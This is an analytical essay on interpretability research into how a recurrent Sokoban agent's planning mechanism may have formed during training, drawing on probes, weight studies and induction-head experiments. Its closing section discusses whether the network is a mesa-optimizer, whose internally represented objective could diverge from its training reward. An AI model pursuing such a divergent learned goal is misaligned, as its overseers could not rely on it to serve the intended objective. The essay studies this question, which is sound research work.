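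A weak agent could be easier or harder to predict than a trained one, depending on how it chooses its moves. If an untrained agent moves at random, its network has no future route to represent, and even a perfect probe of its activations would predict its path poorly. The probe's score would rise as the agent's behaviour became more regular, whether or not the agent had a plan. But an untrained agent that always takes its highest-rated action might walk left until it hits a wall and then keep pushing against it, a path that a simple probe could predict almost perfectly. The Cambridge agent sampled its moves during training and always took its highest-rated action afterwards. The researchers don't specify which method they used to collect data from the checkpoints, and the choice could greatly affect the earliest scores.

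Failed levels add to the problem. An episode ends when the agent solves the level or after 115 to 120 steps, and the finished agent's training episodes lasted about 35 steps on average. If a checkpoint solves half its levels, and the solved ones take about 35 steps, more than three-quarters of its positions come from failures. In many of those positions, a stuck box will already have made the level impossible. According to *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, the finished FAR.AI agent walks in circles until time runs out once it recognizes such a position. If a weaker agent does something similar, nearly every square will have the $C_B$ label "never", while the squares on its circular path will still have directions under $C_A$. As the agent improves, the mix of positions changes, which shifts the labels differently for the two concepts.

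For this reason, even a clear lead for one curve would be hard to interpret. If the $C_A$ score rose first, the network might have begun to plan the agent's path before box routes, or the agent's walking might have become regular before its box pushing did. The fully trained network seems to derive much of the agent's path from the box routes, which makes the first explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

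Researchers could separate these possibilities by adding a fixed set of labels. They could record how the finished agent solves a set of levels, then test how well each checkpoint's activations predict those solutions. A rise in that score couldn't come from changes in the labels. This test would miss early plans that differ from the finished agent's, so the original labels would still be useful. A raw-board baseline for each checkpoint would also help, because it would show how predictable the agent had become from the board alone.

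### Stages that the probes cannot separate

The series is good evidence that the network had decodable plans, and could improve them, well before the end of training. It doesn't show when forward or backward extension appeared, because a completed route has the same labels whichever end it grew from. Even a network that could only extend paths forward might have a positive $\Delta F_1$, because its routes would become more complete with each tick.

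The scores also don't measure how far ahead the early plans reached. A checkpoint that represents the nearest third of every route correctly and nothing beyond it would have a precision of 1 and a recall of one third for each direction, which gives an F1 of 0.5. A checkpoint that represents full-length routes but gets only half of the arrows right would have a precision and recall of 0.5, and therefore the same F1. With a score of about 0.97 for "never", both would have a macro F1 of roughly 0.6, even though a network with short, accurate plans that it can't yet extend is at a quite different stage of development from one with long plans full of mistakes.

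Researchers could use the same probes to separate some of these cases by scoring their accuracy on each route's squares according to distance from the box and from the target. If the plan extends forward, the labels near the box should become correct in the first few ticks and the others later, while backward extension should start with the labels near the target. Repeating this at every checkpoint would show when each pattern began.

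A set of levels that Bush and colleagues built for the finished network would provide another test. Each level has a corridor with a box and a target at the far end, and a second target at the entrance with another box beside it. The tempting first move is to push the nearby box onto the entrance target, but this seals the corridor, so the agent has to recognize that it will need to walk through the entrance later. For corridors of 2, 6, 10 and 14 squares, the finished agent needed 0, 1, 2 and 3 thinking steps, respectively, to solve at least half of the levels. (The paper's summary of the results gives the second length as 4, but the researchers built the levels with 6.) In the examples they decoded, the agent's planned path grew backward from the far box to the entrance, and the first move then changed.

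If earlier checkpoints could solve only the short corridors no matter how long they had to think, their plans probably faded or stopped growing after a few squares. The decoded paths would show whether plans grew backward or forward at that stage, which the solve rate alone couldn't show. The test would only show when the agent's path began to grow backward from a box, and the growth of a box's route from a target could develop differently during training.

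### Comparing the probe series with the weights

In the FAR.AI network, the winner-takes-all index of Taufeeque and colleagues reached +1 at 19 million steps, which falls inside the 50-million-step window of the probe series. Both networks therefore developed some of their planning structure within the first tens of millions of steps. A closer comparison depends on how one converts time in one run into time in the other:

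| Basis for the conversion | Cambridge equivalent of 19 million FAR.AI steps |
|---|---|
| Game steps | 19 million |
| Fraction of the whole run | 2.4 million |
| Number of weight updates | 1.2 million |

The last figure adjusts for the FAR.AI run's batches, which were sixteen times larger. None of the three conversions is clearly right. Larger batches make the direction of each update more reliable, so an update in the FAR.AI run probably achieved more than one in the Cambridge run, but not necessarily sixteen times more. The different observations and step penalties could shift the timing further. The range of 1.2 to 19 million steps is too wide to tell whether the probes would have found plans before or after the weights took on their winner-takes-all pattern.

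The Cambridge checkpoints are about 3,125 weight updates apart, whereas the transition in the FAR.AI weights between 10 and 19 million steps took only about 1,750 updates. If the Cambridge network changed as much with each update, the whole transition could have happened between two neighbouring checkpoints. Several parts that formed one after another could then have appeared together in the probe series.

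Training probes on the FAR.AI checkpoints would make a conversion unnecessary, because the weights and the decoded plans would come from the same run.

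## Whether simple local rules come before planning

The finished networks sometimes make an obvious push that ruins the level, but this doesn't show that they followed simple local rules before they learned to plan. If a local rule causes the push, that rule could have formed before planning, alongside it or long afterwards. The push may not come from a separate rule at all, since a network that plans well but has to move before its plan is complete would make the same mistake.

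### An obvious push that blocks the way

Bush and colleagues built two sets of levels around this mistake. In the corridor levels, the agent starts next to the box at the entrance, and the push that puts this box on the entrance target also stops the agent from reaching the far box. There are 80 levels for each corridor length, which the researchers made by rotating and reflecting hand-built designs. (They mention eight designs, which would give only 64 levels under the eight symmetries of a square.)

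A rule such as "push a box onto an adjacent target" would produce the bad push, but it wouldn't explain the effect of thinking steps. The board doesn't change while the agent waits, so the rule should favour the same push after any wait and at any corridor length. But the finished agent needed one more thinking step for every four extra squares of corridor. At three ticks per step, this fits a path growing by about 1.3 squares per tick, well below the kernels' limit of three. The estimate is rough because it rests on four lengths and whole game steps, and a 14-square corridor has to bend to fit on an 8×8 board.

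The decoded plans also suggest this. In five levels with 14-square corridors, the plan at the third tick was to walk straight into the entrance box and push it onto the target. During the thinking steps, once the agent's path had extended back to the entrance, the plan changed to pushing that box aside. The agent failed all five levels when it had to act immediately and solved all five after five thinking steps.

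The path-building mechanism in the FAR.AI network may explain why the bad push would come first. The route from the entrance box to its target is one square long. The encoder activates squares beside boxes and targets before any path has grown, so this route could be complete at the first tick, while the path to the far box is still short. On this account, the planning mechanism produces the greedy push when it has too little time to finish. The explanation combines evidence from two networks, and neither team tested it directly. Suppressing the path activation on the entrance box's square could test it. If the agent still made the push, something other than the stored route must be producing it.

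The second set contains 200 "Cutoff" levels, 25 designs in eight orientations each. They are built like the corridor levels, except that the agent starts one square away from the entrance box. The agent solved none of these levels without thinking steps and the vast majority with them. The score of zero probably reflects which designs the researchers chose. It doesn't show that the agent always takes an obvious push, because the agent solved at least half of the two-square corridor levels without thinking steps.

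Bush and colleagues then tested whether editing the cell state could make up for the missing thinking time. In one version, they edited the entrance square, adding the $C_A$ direction for stepping into the corridor, as if the agent's path had already grown back that far. In another, they added a $C_B$ direction at the entrance box to make the agent push it out of the way. Both edits could make the agent solve levels that it otherwise failed. The agent-path edit was highly successful in the second layer, where the box edit did no better than random vectors, but the box edit was much more successful in the third layer.

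The researchers suggest that the network detects conflicts between plans in the second layer or between the second and third. The agent-path edit matters most here because it contains no information about the entrance box but still changes what the agent does with it. The bad push may still come from a local rule, but if so, the planned path can override that rule.

### Haste on ordinary levels

Garriga-Alonso and colleagues found a similar tendency in the FAR.AI network on medium levels. On levels that the agent solved with six thinking steps but not without them, the extra steps led it to place the first three boxes later and the fourth earlier. Averaged over all levels, thinking steps led it to place all four boxes earlier. This fits their hypothesis that the agent sometimes finds a greedy solution for a few boxes, carries it out at once and leaves the rest of the level unsolvable.

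The result for the first three boxes is more reliable than the result for the fourth. The agent failed all of these levels without thinking steps, and the averages leave out boxes it never placed, so few levels can contribute a time for the fourth box. The comparison also selects levels on which starting immediately went badly. The 2.2% of levels that the agent solved only without thinking steps would be a useful control. If the agent also placed the first boxes later in its successful attempts at those levels, the delay would be linked to success rather than to thinking steps.

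Acting quickly also isn't always a mistake. The agent solved 50.2% of the medium levels with the same return whether or not it had thinking steps. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues point out that an agent may do better on average by acting quickly and occasionally failing, because every step reduces its reward.

A rough calculation shows how strong this incentive is. Training counts a reward that arrives $t$ steps later at $0.97^t$ of its value, and the median training level takes 30 steps to solve. Waiting six steps first reduces the value of the completion bonus from

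$$10 \times 0.97^{30} \approx 4.0 \quad\text{to}\quad 10 \times 0.97^{36} \approx 3.3.$$

The step penalties add nearly 0.6, so waiting reduces the reward by about 1.2 points. Solving a level that would otherwise fail gains roughly 4.7 points: 3.3 for the bonus, 0.3 for the last box and about 1.0 in avoided penalties. Waiting is therefore worthwhile only if it raises the chance of solving a level by at least about 25 percentage points. After 100 million training steps, the network already solved 95.4% of unfiltered test levels, so waiting on every level would have lowered the total reward even if it had made every failed level succeed.

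The training incentives thus favored keeping or strengthening a hasty default long after the network could plan. The agent's best policy would be to wait only on levels that seem to need it, and its habit of walking in circles at the start of some levels looks like an imperfect version of this. So a greedy move by the finished network is poor evidence of what it did early in training.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues found the same pattern in a smaller network, DRC(1,1), which has a single recurrent layer that runs once per game step. A probe could decode future box moves from its activations, though it was less accurate about distant moves than the probe on DRC(3,3). Thinking steps again made the network place the first three boxes later and the fourth sooner. Greedy play and short-range planning can evidently coexist in one network. An early DRC(3,3) checkpoint might resemble a fully trained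 DRC(1,1). If so, a period of training that looked like simple rule-following would already include some planning.

### Easy and medium levels during training

If simple local rules came before planning, they would have to earn reward without a plan. This is possible, because the memoryless DRC(1,1) that Guez and colleagues used to select the medium levels solved about 95% of the unfiltered levels. Its hidden state was empty and it ran for only one tick, so its recurrent kernels had nothing to act on, and it could not lengthen a path by applying a kernel repeatedly.

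The published layer sizes show that, before the output head, each position in the network depended on a patch of the picture between four and five squares wide. The head then combined all the positions through one hidden layer of 256 units. This could express more than a simple local rule, so the 95% is an upper estimate of what purely local rules can achieve. Still, most easy levels don't require the path-building mechanism.

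A network could therefore learn such rules first and start to plan only when they stopped improving its performance. The FAR.AI run does not fit that sequence well. Its network already benefited strongly from thinking steps 70 million steps into training, but reached 95.4% on unfiltered levels only at about 100 million. Planning seems to have become useful before the network matched the memoryless one, and so before the rules had reached their limit. However, the two networks trained under different conditions, and a rules-only stage could still have occupied the first few million steps.

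After 100 million steps, the FAR.AI network solved 47.9% of the medium levels, each of which the memoryless network had failed ten times. This may be a better sign of planning, but some of the success may only mean that the two networks make different mistakes. A second memoryless network, trained from other random weights, would probably solve some of the levels that the first one failed. Its success rate would be a baseline for what a network can do on medium levels without memory, but Guez and colleagues don't report one.

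Garriga-Alonso and colleagues compared checkpoints of the DRC and of a ResNet, which can't use thinking steps. When checkpoints of the two networks were equally good on easy levels, they were also about equally good on harder ones, though the ResNet took longer to reach the same performance.

| Unfiltered levels solved | Network | Training steps | Medium levels solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95.4% | DRC(3,3) | 100 million | 47.9% |
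| 95.4% | ResNet | 1 billion | 50.0% |
| 97.9% | DRC(3,3) | 500 million | 66.6% |
| 97.9% | ResNet | 2 billion | 59.4% |

The seven-point difference in the lower half of the table is less impressive than it looks. The unfiltered test set has 1,000 levels, so each 97.9% is uncertain by about half a point. In this range, the DRC's success on medium levels rose by more than seven points for every one-point rise on unfiltered levels.

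A success curve by difficulty therefore can't show when a DRC switched from rules to planning, because the ResNet, a quite different network, produces almost the same curve. The ResNet also can't serve as an example of a rules-only network, because it seems to work out long routes in a single pass. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues predicted its box moves 50 steps ahead from its activations with about 80% accuracy.

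Another hint that easy levels matter early comes from Guez and colleagues, who found that networks trained on only 1,000 distinct levels solved a smaller share of their own training levels than networks trained on larger sets. They attribute this to exploration, since a large set includes enough easy levels to form a natural curriculum that leads to harder ones. The first rewards probably do come from easy levels, but a network can earn them with either a two-square plan or a rule that imitates one, so this finding doesn't show which forms first.

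### Parts of the network that could hold simple rules

The encoder kernels are the most plausible place for an early rule, because they mark squares beside boxes and targets without any recurrence. Taufeeque and colleagues show a level with two equally good routes, where the encoder makes both visible at the first tick. A sum of linear signals can't express "push only if there is both a box here and a target there", but the recurrent layers multiply their gates together, so two encoder kernels that feed different gates could produce such a rule in a single layer. The same kernels could later have supplied starting points for longer paths, in which case the early rule would have become part of the planner instead of remaining separate from it.

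The next-action channels are harder to interpret. Any policy, planned or not, has to turn internal signals into one of four moves, so channels of this kind would be useful from the start of training. They might first have taken their input from the encoder and only later from the path channels. In the finished network, the path channels largely control them. When Taufeeque and colleagues edited the box- and agent-movement channels together, the agent made the move they had chosen in 88.1% of positions. Strong rules that bypassed the path channels should have caused more of these edits to fail. The remaining 12% may include positions where such rules determine the move, but it also includes edits that failed for other reasons.

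Some rules may instead help the network avoid pushes that make a level unsolvable. A small kernel could detect that a corner would trap a box, because this depends only on the walls next to it. But the network wouldn't necessarily learn such a simple rule early. Getting a box stuck brings no immediate penalty, and an agent that fails most levels anyway loses little by it. The rule becomes much more valuable once the agent can complete the rest of the level, so it could well have formed after planning began.

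Taufeeque and colleagues write that the 37 non-path channels hold mostly short-term information, with "some state for move selection heuristics". Such heuristics could still contribute substantially even though erasing these channels' memory causes only a modest loss, because a rule that depends only on the current board needs no memory. Measuring their contribution would require disabling the channels throughout the computation, not just erasing their memory.

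### Remains of an earlier stage or later additions

The best argument for treating these parts as remains of earlier, simpler rules is that each could have increased reward before the full mechanism existed. An encoder kernel that favours pushes toward a nearby target would help on easy levels even if the network could not extend a path any further. A plan extension kernel helps only if there is already a segment to extend and the extended plan can affect the next move, so training would plausibly first strengthen the parts that work alone.

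Early kernels that planning later made redundant could also have survived to the end of training, perhaps among the 21 channels without a label. Many training procedures shrink weights that serve no purpose, but the FAR.AI run did this only to the output heads, and so weakly that the researchers believe it had essentially no effect. However, a redundant early kernel may look just like one that never did anything, since both could appear as an irregular pattern with little influence on behaviour.

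However, simple rules can also improve late in training. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues tentatively use this to explain why thinking steps later became less useful on medium levels. They did not identify the rules or measure them at different checkpoints, so this too remains a guess, but it reverses the usual order. A network could first solve a common situation by growing a path and later learn a shortcut that gives the same answer at once.

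One of Guez and colleagues' experiments gives some direct evidence about early learning. When they removed the connections that summarize each channel over the whole board and feed the summary back to every square, the network learned significantly more slowly at first but eventually performed just as well. Early in training, the network may depend on these summaries because it can't yet carry information across the board one square at a time. That would support an early stage with simpler computation, though not with strictly local rules, since the summaries cover the entire board. The connections may also speed up the learning of planning itself. In the fully trained FAR.AI network, they help copy the next move to every square, which would be useful in either case.

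### Testing checkpoints against a rule

Neither research team compared the choices of its early checkpoints with those of a model that uses only local rules. A simpler test is whether some checkpoints solved a fair number of levels but gained nothing from extra thinking time, as we would expect from a stage of simple rules. Bush and colleagues collected most of the data for this test in their thinking-step runs, but they report only how many extra levels each checkpoint solved. Results on unfiltered levels would be even more useful, because simple rules should succeed there first.

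For a fuller test, researchers could train a small model to predict each checkpoint's moves from the squares around the agent. High accuracy alone would not show that the agent follows a local rule. If, for example, a rule and a complete plan lead to the same move in 90% of positions, an agent that always followed its plan would still match the rule 90% of the time. The informative positions are the other 10%, where the rule and the plan lead to different moves.

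The corridor levels are designed to supply such positions. An agent that only follows a rule should push the entrance box onto its target at every corridor length, and thinking steps should not help. An agent with a slow or short-range search should make the same push in long corridors but avoid it in short ones, at least when it has time to think. A checkpoint that rarely pushes boxes would also avoid the mistake, so the researchers would need to count how often the agent pushes the box aside and then enters the corridor. They might also need more frequent checkpoints from the earliest part of training to catch a brief stage of simple rules.

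## Whether the components could be learned one at a time

No published work has measured forward extension, backward extension, turns and pruning separately through training, but we can still ask how much each would have helped a network that lacked the others.

The argument for gradual assembly requires that each part of the planner raise reward, either alone or together with parts that already exist, and that the parts can be ordered so that each comes after those it depends on. If both conditions hold, training could have built the planner one part at a time, though a particular run might still have developed differently.

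### What each part would be worth

The table lists the parts in one plausible order. Its entries come from reasoning about the finished mechanism, and nobody has measured these benefits at early checkpoints.

| Part | Levels it would first help with | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Marked squares beside boxes and targets | A box a few squares from a target in a straight line | Some link from the marks to the next move |
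| Backward extension by one square | Straight routes just beyond the encoder's reach | Marks beside targets |
| Forward extension by one square | Few by itself; longer routes once backward extension exists | Marks beside boxes |
| Turns | Targets around a corner | Straight segments |
| Pruning | Levels with dead ends | Extension both ways, and negative values at walls |
| Winner-takes-all mechanism | Boxes with several possible routes | Rival paths at the same square |

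The first row is easy to believe, because a mark that leads the agent to push a nearby box onto a target earns reward immediately, even if the agent later fails the level. The mark must affect the choice of move, but even random initial weights give it a weak effect.

Extension can also start small. Suppose a target's signal has to cross $m$ squares beyond the encoder's reach to get to a box, and a backward weight $b$ multiplies it at each square. The signal arrives with strength $b^m$, so a small increase in $b$ strengthens it at the rate $m\,b^{m-1}$:

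| Backward weight | 1 square beyond | 2 squares beyond | 5 squares beyond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.0005 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 1.6 | 2.0 |

While the weight is small, training increases it almost entirely because of routes that are one square too long for the encoder. Once the weight has grown, longer routes benefit too, without a new component, because the same kernel applies at every square. This is probably the best argument for gradual assembly.

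Forward extension looks less useful by itself than backward extension. The agent has to choose a push at the box's current square, and backward extension brings information about the target to that square. Forward extension carries the box's signal away toward the target, and since the encoder can start segments from a box in several directions, longer segments don't indicate which direction is right. They might still help the critic estimate the remaining reward, or affect the move through the summaries of each channel over the whole board. If this reasoning is right, backward extension should develop first. A run in which forward extension developed first and raised the solve rate before backward extension appeared would refute this reasoning.

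Turns need a straight segment to start from. Pruning may not need to be learned separately, because it reuses the extension weights and the negative values at walls, which are useful as soon as paths can grow too far.

The winner-takes-all mechanism is of little use until rival paths exist. Simple rivals exist very early, because the encoder can mark two directions at the same box before any path has grown. But the output head already selects one of four moves, so suppression inside the network adds little when a single push is at stake. Suppression is more useful when a route takes many steps and the agent might otherwise switch between two half-finished routes. In the FAR.AI run, the index was about −1 for the first 10 million steps, which means that rival directions supported one another slightly on average. The averages were so close to zero that this may mean nothing, but they give no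 sign that suppression developed first.

### Why forward and backward extension might form together

The forward and backward weights of a "right" channel can lie in the same kernel, two positions apart, where they multiply the same activations. Let $a(x)$ be the channel's activation at square $x$, and let $\delta(x)$ be how much a little more activation there would raise the reward. Ignoring the gates and considering one use of the kernel, the signals that train the forward weight $f$ and the backward weight $b$ are

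$$\frac{\partial R}{\partial f} = \sum_x \delta(x)\,a(x-1), \qquad \frac{\partial R}{\partial b} = \sum_x \delta(x)\,a(x+1).$$

Suppose a straight route has six squares, and extra activation would help equally on all of them. If all six squares are already active, each sum has five equal terms. If only the first and last are active, each sum has one. Either way, a level with this route strengthens both weights by the same amount.

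This result depends on credit being equal along the route. If only the box's current square mattered, $\delta(x)$ would be zero everywhere else, and the forward weight would receive no signal from the route because no planned square lies behind the box. The backward weight would still receive a signal. Actual credit is probably between these two cases, since the next push depends on the box's current square, but the network keeps the rest of the route in its hidden state and uses it a few steps later. Both Sokoban runs trained on 20-step sequences, long enough for squares several pushes away to receive some credit.

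A stronger reason to expect the components to form together is that extending the forward and backward segments may become valuable only when the two meet. In the simplest model, reward is the product of a forward weight $f$ and a backward weight $b$, $R = fb$. Each weight grows at a rate equal to its effect on reward, so $f$ grows at rate $b$ and $b$ grows at rate $f$. If $f$ starts at 0.03 and $b$ at 0.01, both reach about 0.40 after three units of time. The threefold difference almost disappears because the larger weight makes the smaller one grow faster.

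If backward extension also earns reward by itself, so that $R = b + fb$, and both weights start at zero, the backward weight passes 0.5 after 0.48 units of training time and the forward weight after 0.96. The extra term makes the two form in sequence rather than together, but the forward weight takes only twice as long, so widely spaced checkpoints could miss the gap. The disagreement over order is therefore largely about how much reward a network can earn with only one kind of extension, which nobody has measured in Sokoban.

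### Intervening while a network learns

Researchers have tested this sort of dependence in another kind of network, the transformer, which most language models use. Transformers often learn a mechanism called an induction head, which continues repeated patterns. If B followed A earlier in the text, the induction head predicts B when A appears again. This requires an earlier layer that attaches information about each item to the item after it, and a later layer that uses that information to find what followed A and copy it to the output.

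Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, trained small two-layer transformers on sequences of two labelled images followed by a third image to label. The labels changed at random from sequence to sequence, so the network had to read the answer from the context. It first learned to guess between the two labels in the sequence, and its accuracy stayed at 50% for some time before rising abruptly to nearly 100%.

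To find the cause of the delay, the researchers forced one part of the mechanism to work perfectly from the first training step and let the network learn the rest, a method they call clamping.

| Part fixed from the start | How the rest formed |
|---|---|
| None | Plateau, then a change lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| Attention to the previous item | Much as before |
| The whole first layer | Plateau, then a change lasting about 75,000 iterations |
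| Copying the label to the output | Short plateau, then a change lasting about 50,000 iterations |
| Finding the right item | Smooth improvement with no plateau |

The researchers concluded that three subcircuits have to work together: the first layer, the matching step in the second layer, and the copying step. Copying improves smoothly when the other two are already in place, and matching improves almost smoothly under the same condition. The plateau arises because each subcircuit helps little without the others. The researchers reproduced the effect with a toy model in which the loss depends on a product of three learned vectors, much like the product of forward and backward weights above.

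The clamping study also used a method closer to that of the Sokoban studies. It took checkpoints from an ordinary run and supplied the perfect part to each one afterwards, rather than fixing the part throughout training. Copying then seemed to emerge abruptly, even though clamping had shown that it can form smoothly. A part can thus appear to form suddenly because it depends on something else. All the Sokoban evidence on order comes from checkpoints of ordinary runs, so the rapid change in the winner-takes-all averages by 19 million steps doesn't show whether suppression was hard to learn or depended on another part.

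Later experiments show that a part can also form for one purpose and then serve another. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a network trained on sequences it could label either from the context or partly from associations stored in its weights. The network quickly learned to use the context, but later came to rely on the stored associations. When the data allowed only the context strategy to work, learning got stuck on a plateau. It was fast again when the network's second layer was taken from a network that had ended up relying on stored associations.

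They then took second layers from a network that had never been able to use the context strategy. Layers taken after about 10 to 32 million training sequences made the strategy learnable, but earlier and later ones did not. Similarly, in Sokoban, encoder marks that first served a greedy rule could have made path extension learnable. But the failure of the later layers suggests that a part may stop being reusable if it specializes too far for its first use.

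Other researchers now intervene on the training data or the loss. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) reports that changing the data strengthened or weakened induction heads in a language model with 14 million parameters, while the heads kept their copying function. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) uses a modified loss to suppress copying throughout training in models with 1 billion and 2.8 billion parameters, so such interventions aren't limited to tiny networks.

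A Sokoban version could hold every backward weight at zero during training to test whether forward extension still forms and still raises the solve rate. Supplying a finished part would be harder. Singh and colleagues found in 2024 that a first layer from a fully trained network helped a new network much more when both had started from the same random weights, because a layer has to store information where the next layer reads it. Path channels also differ between runs. Researchers could avoid this problem by choosing a few channels in advance and writing correct routes into them. They could also train on levels without dead ends. If pruning is a by-product of extension, the network should still be able to prune.

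### Theories of learning in stages

For induction heads, there is also a proof of the order in which the steps are learned. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) reduces the mechanism to three numbers, one for each step, and counts a step as learned once its number passes one half. The network always learns the steps in the reverse of the order in which it uses them: the output step first, then the matching step in the second layer, and finally the step in the first layer.

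The output step is learned first because it is useful alone. Before either attention layer has learned anything, the second layer passes on an average of everything in the context, which includes the right answer. With $N$ items in the context, the training signal for the output step is proportional to $1/N$, while the signals for the other two are at most proportional to $1/N^2$. Once the output step works, matching becomes useful, and then the first layer does. A planner might similarly learn first to turn marks into moves, then to use marks near the box, and later to bring in information from far away. The proof can't establish this, because it assumes that the weights start at exactly zero, that only the three numbers can change, that every update averages over all possible data, and that the question always concerns the last pair.

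A more general theory also predicts learning in stages. At a saddle point, the slope of the loss is zero but some directions still lead downhill. A network that starts with very small weights can stay near one saddle for a while, then its loss drops quickly until it slows near the next. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) extends this account to several architectures, including convolutional ones. In the paper, a solution is simple if it needs few hidden units, which in a convolutional network means few kernels. A DRC might therefore use one or two effective kernels at first and more later in training.

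*Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026) shows that these networks learn the patterns in their data from strongest to weakest. A pattern of strength $\sigma$ becomes active when rescaled training time passes $1/(2\sigma)$, so a pattern of strength 2 appears at time 0.25 and one of strength 0.5 at time 1. Between those times the network's output seems constant, although the weights for the next pattern are growing from a very small size. The small averages in the FAR.AI weights over the first 10 million steps could hide growth of this kind, but they have many other possible explanations.

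The proofs don't yet cover networks like the DRC. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2026) analyzes how a deep network leaves its first saddle, and *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) calls the whole course of training in deeper networks an open problem. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) argues that the saddle-to-saddle account applies best to early learning and simple settings, and that larger networks add noisy, high-dimensional effects that it leaves out.

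Reinforcement learning brings in another complication, because the agent's behaviour determines its data. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, address this with a theory of an idealized Bayesian learner. Roughly, after $n$ episodes the learner favours the policy with the smallest value of

$$nG + \lambda \log n,$$

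where $G$ is the policy's regret (how far its reward falls short of the best possible) and $\lambda$ measures its complexity. If a complex policy has 0.01 less regret than a simple one but a complexity that is 10 higher, the learner switches to it after about 9,100 episodes.

The researchers tested the prediction on an agent that looks for cheese in an 11×11 room. In the run they illustrate, the agent first moved up or left at random, then headed reliably for the top-left region, passing through the cheese when it could, and finally went straight to the cheese wherever it was. Their estimate of complexity rose sharply each time regret fell. This is good evidence that a reinforcement learner can pass through crude rules on its way to a better policy. But the cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of the episodes, so the task was designed to reward the crude rule of heading there.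 The stages also describe only the agent's behaviour, so they don't show which internal part formed first.

The agent was a convolutional network with no memory, trained by a simpler method than the Sokoban agents. A DRC reuses the same recurrent kernels at every tick, so its reward depends on high powers of individual weights as well as on products of different weights. It also has gates, a critic that learns at the same time, and, in the FAR.AI run, an optimizer that rescales every update. Even without these additions, Elliott and colleagues say the link between their Bayesian learner and ordinary gradient training is an open problem. The theories therefore make it plausible that Sokoban agents learn in stages, but can't predict the order of those stages.

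### The claim that the network is a mesa-optimizer

Evan Hubinger and colleagues introduced the term "mesa-optimizer" in 2019 for a learned system that is itself an optimizer, meaning that it searches through possible plans or actions for ones that score well on an internally represented objective. The idea matters for AI safety because this objective could differ from the one used in training. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that such agents exist and offer the Sokoban network as an example.

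They compare the network with a conventional search program, which needs a representation of states, a transition model, a rule for what to explore next, and a way to score plans. The extension kernels supply part of the transition model, and the path activations serve as the scores. The researchers also argue that these scores differ from the training reward because they leave out the penalty for extra steps. With an artificial starting state, the network took the longer of two routes. They consider the difference benign, since short routes normally connect first.

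The evidence for internal planning is strong. The network represents alternative routes before acting, discards some of them, and usually follows the one that remains, even when researchers have edited it. It is less clear whether the network has an objective of its own. The scores have a built-in bias toward some directions, and the mechanism could be described as a fixed spreading process that tends to end in a good route, much as water poured into a maze reaches the exit without scoring the alternatives. The comparison is imperfect because the network can abandon a route and grow another, but the finished mechanism has no obvious separate place where an objective is stored.

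The preference for short routes is ambiguous for the same reason. The network's objective may be to find any connected route, with short ones favored only as a side effect of timing, or it may include shortness, with the race between paths as the way the network achieves it. Both explanations fit ordinary levels. The artificial level shows that the race can select a longer route, which is consistent with an objective that ignores length and with an imperfect method of finding short routes. A more direct test would change the signals that mark a target so that they mark an empty square instead. If the network then planned complete routes to that square, its goal would be a distinct component that directs the rest of the planning process.

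Whether the finished network is a mesa-optimizer depends on what it computes now, so evidence of gradual assembly wouldn't settle the question. It would show how ordinary reward training can produce a mesa-optimizer without having to find all its parts at once. Training might then have produced a series of networks whose plans reached further and which recovered from more mistakes, with no single checkpoint at which the network became a mesa-optimizer. The network would also have learned to make the marks beside targets before it learned the search that now aims at them, so a simple reactive rule would have fixed the goal before the network could plan.

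Joint formation would also be compatible with the mesa-optimizer claim, but the change would be harder to anticipate from earlier checkpoints because the separate parts would be of little use until they began to work together. Neither joint nor sequential formation would show whether the learned goal stays close to the training reward in unfamiliar levels.
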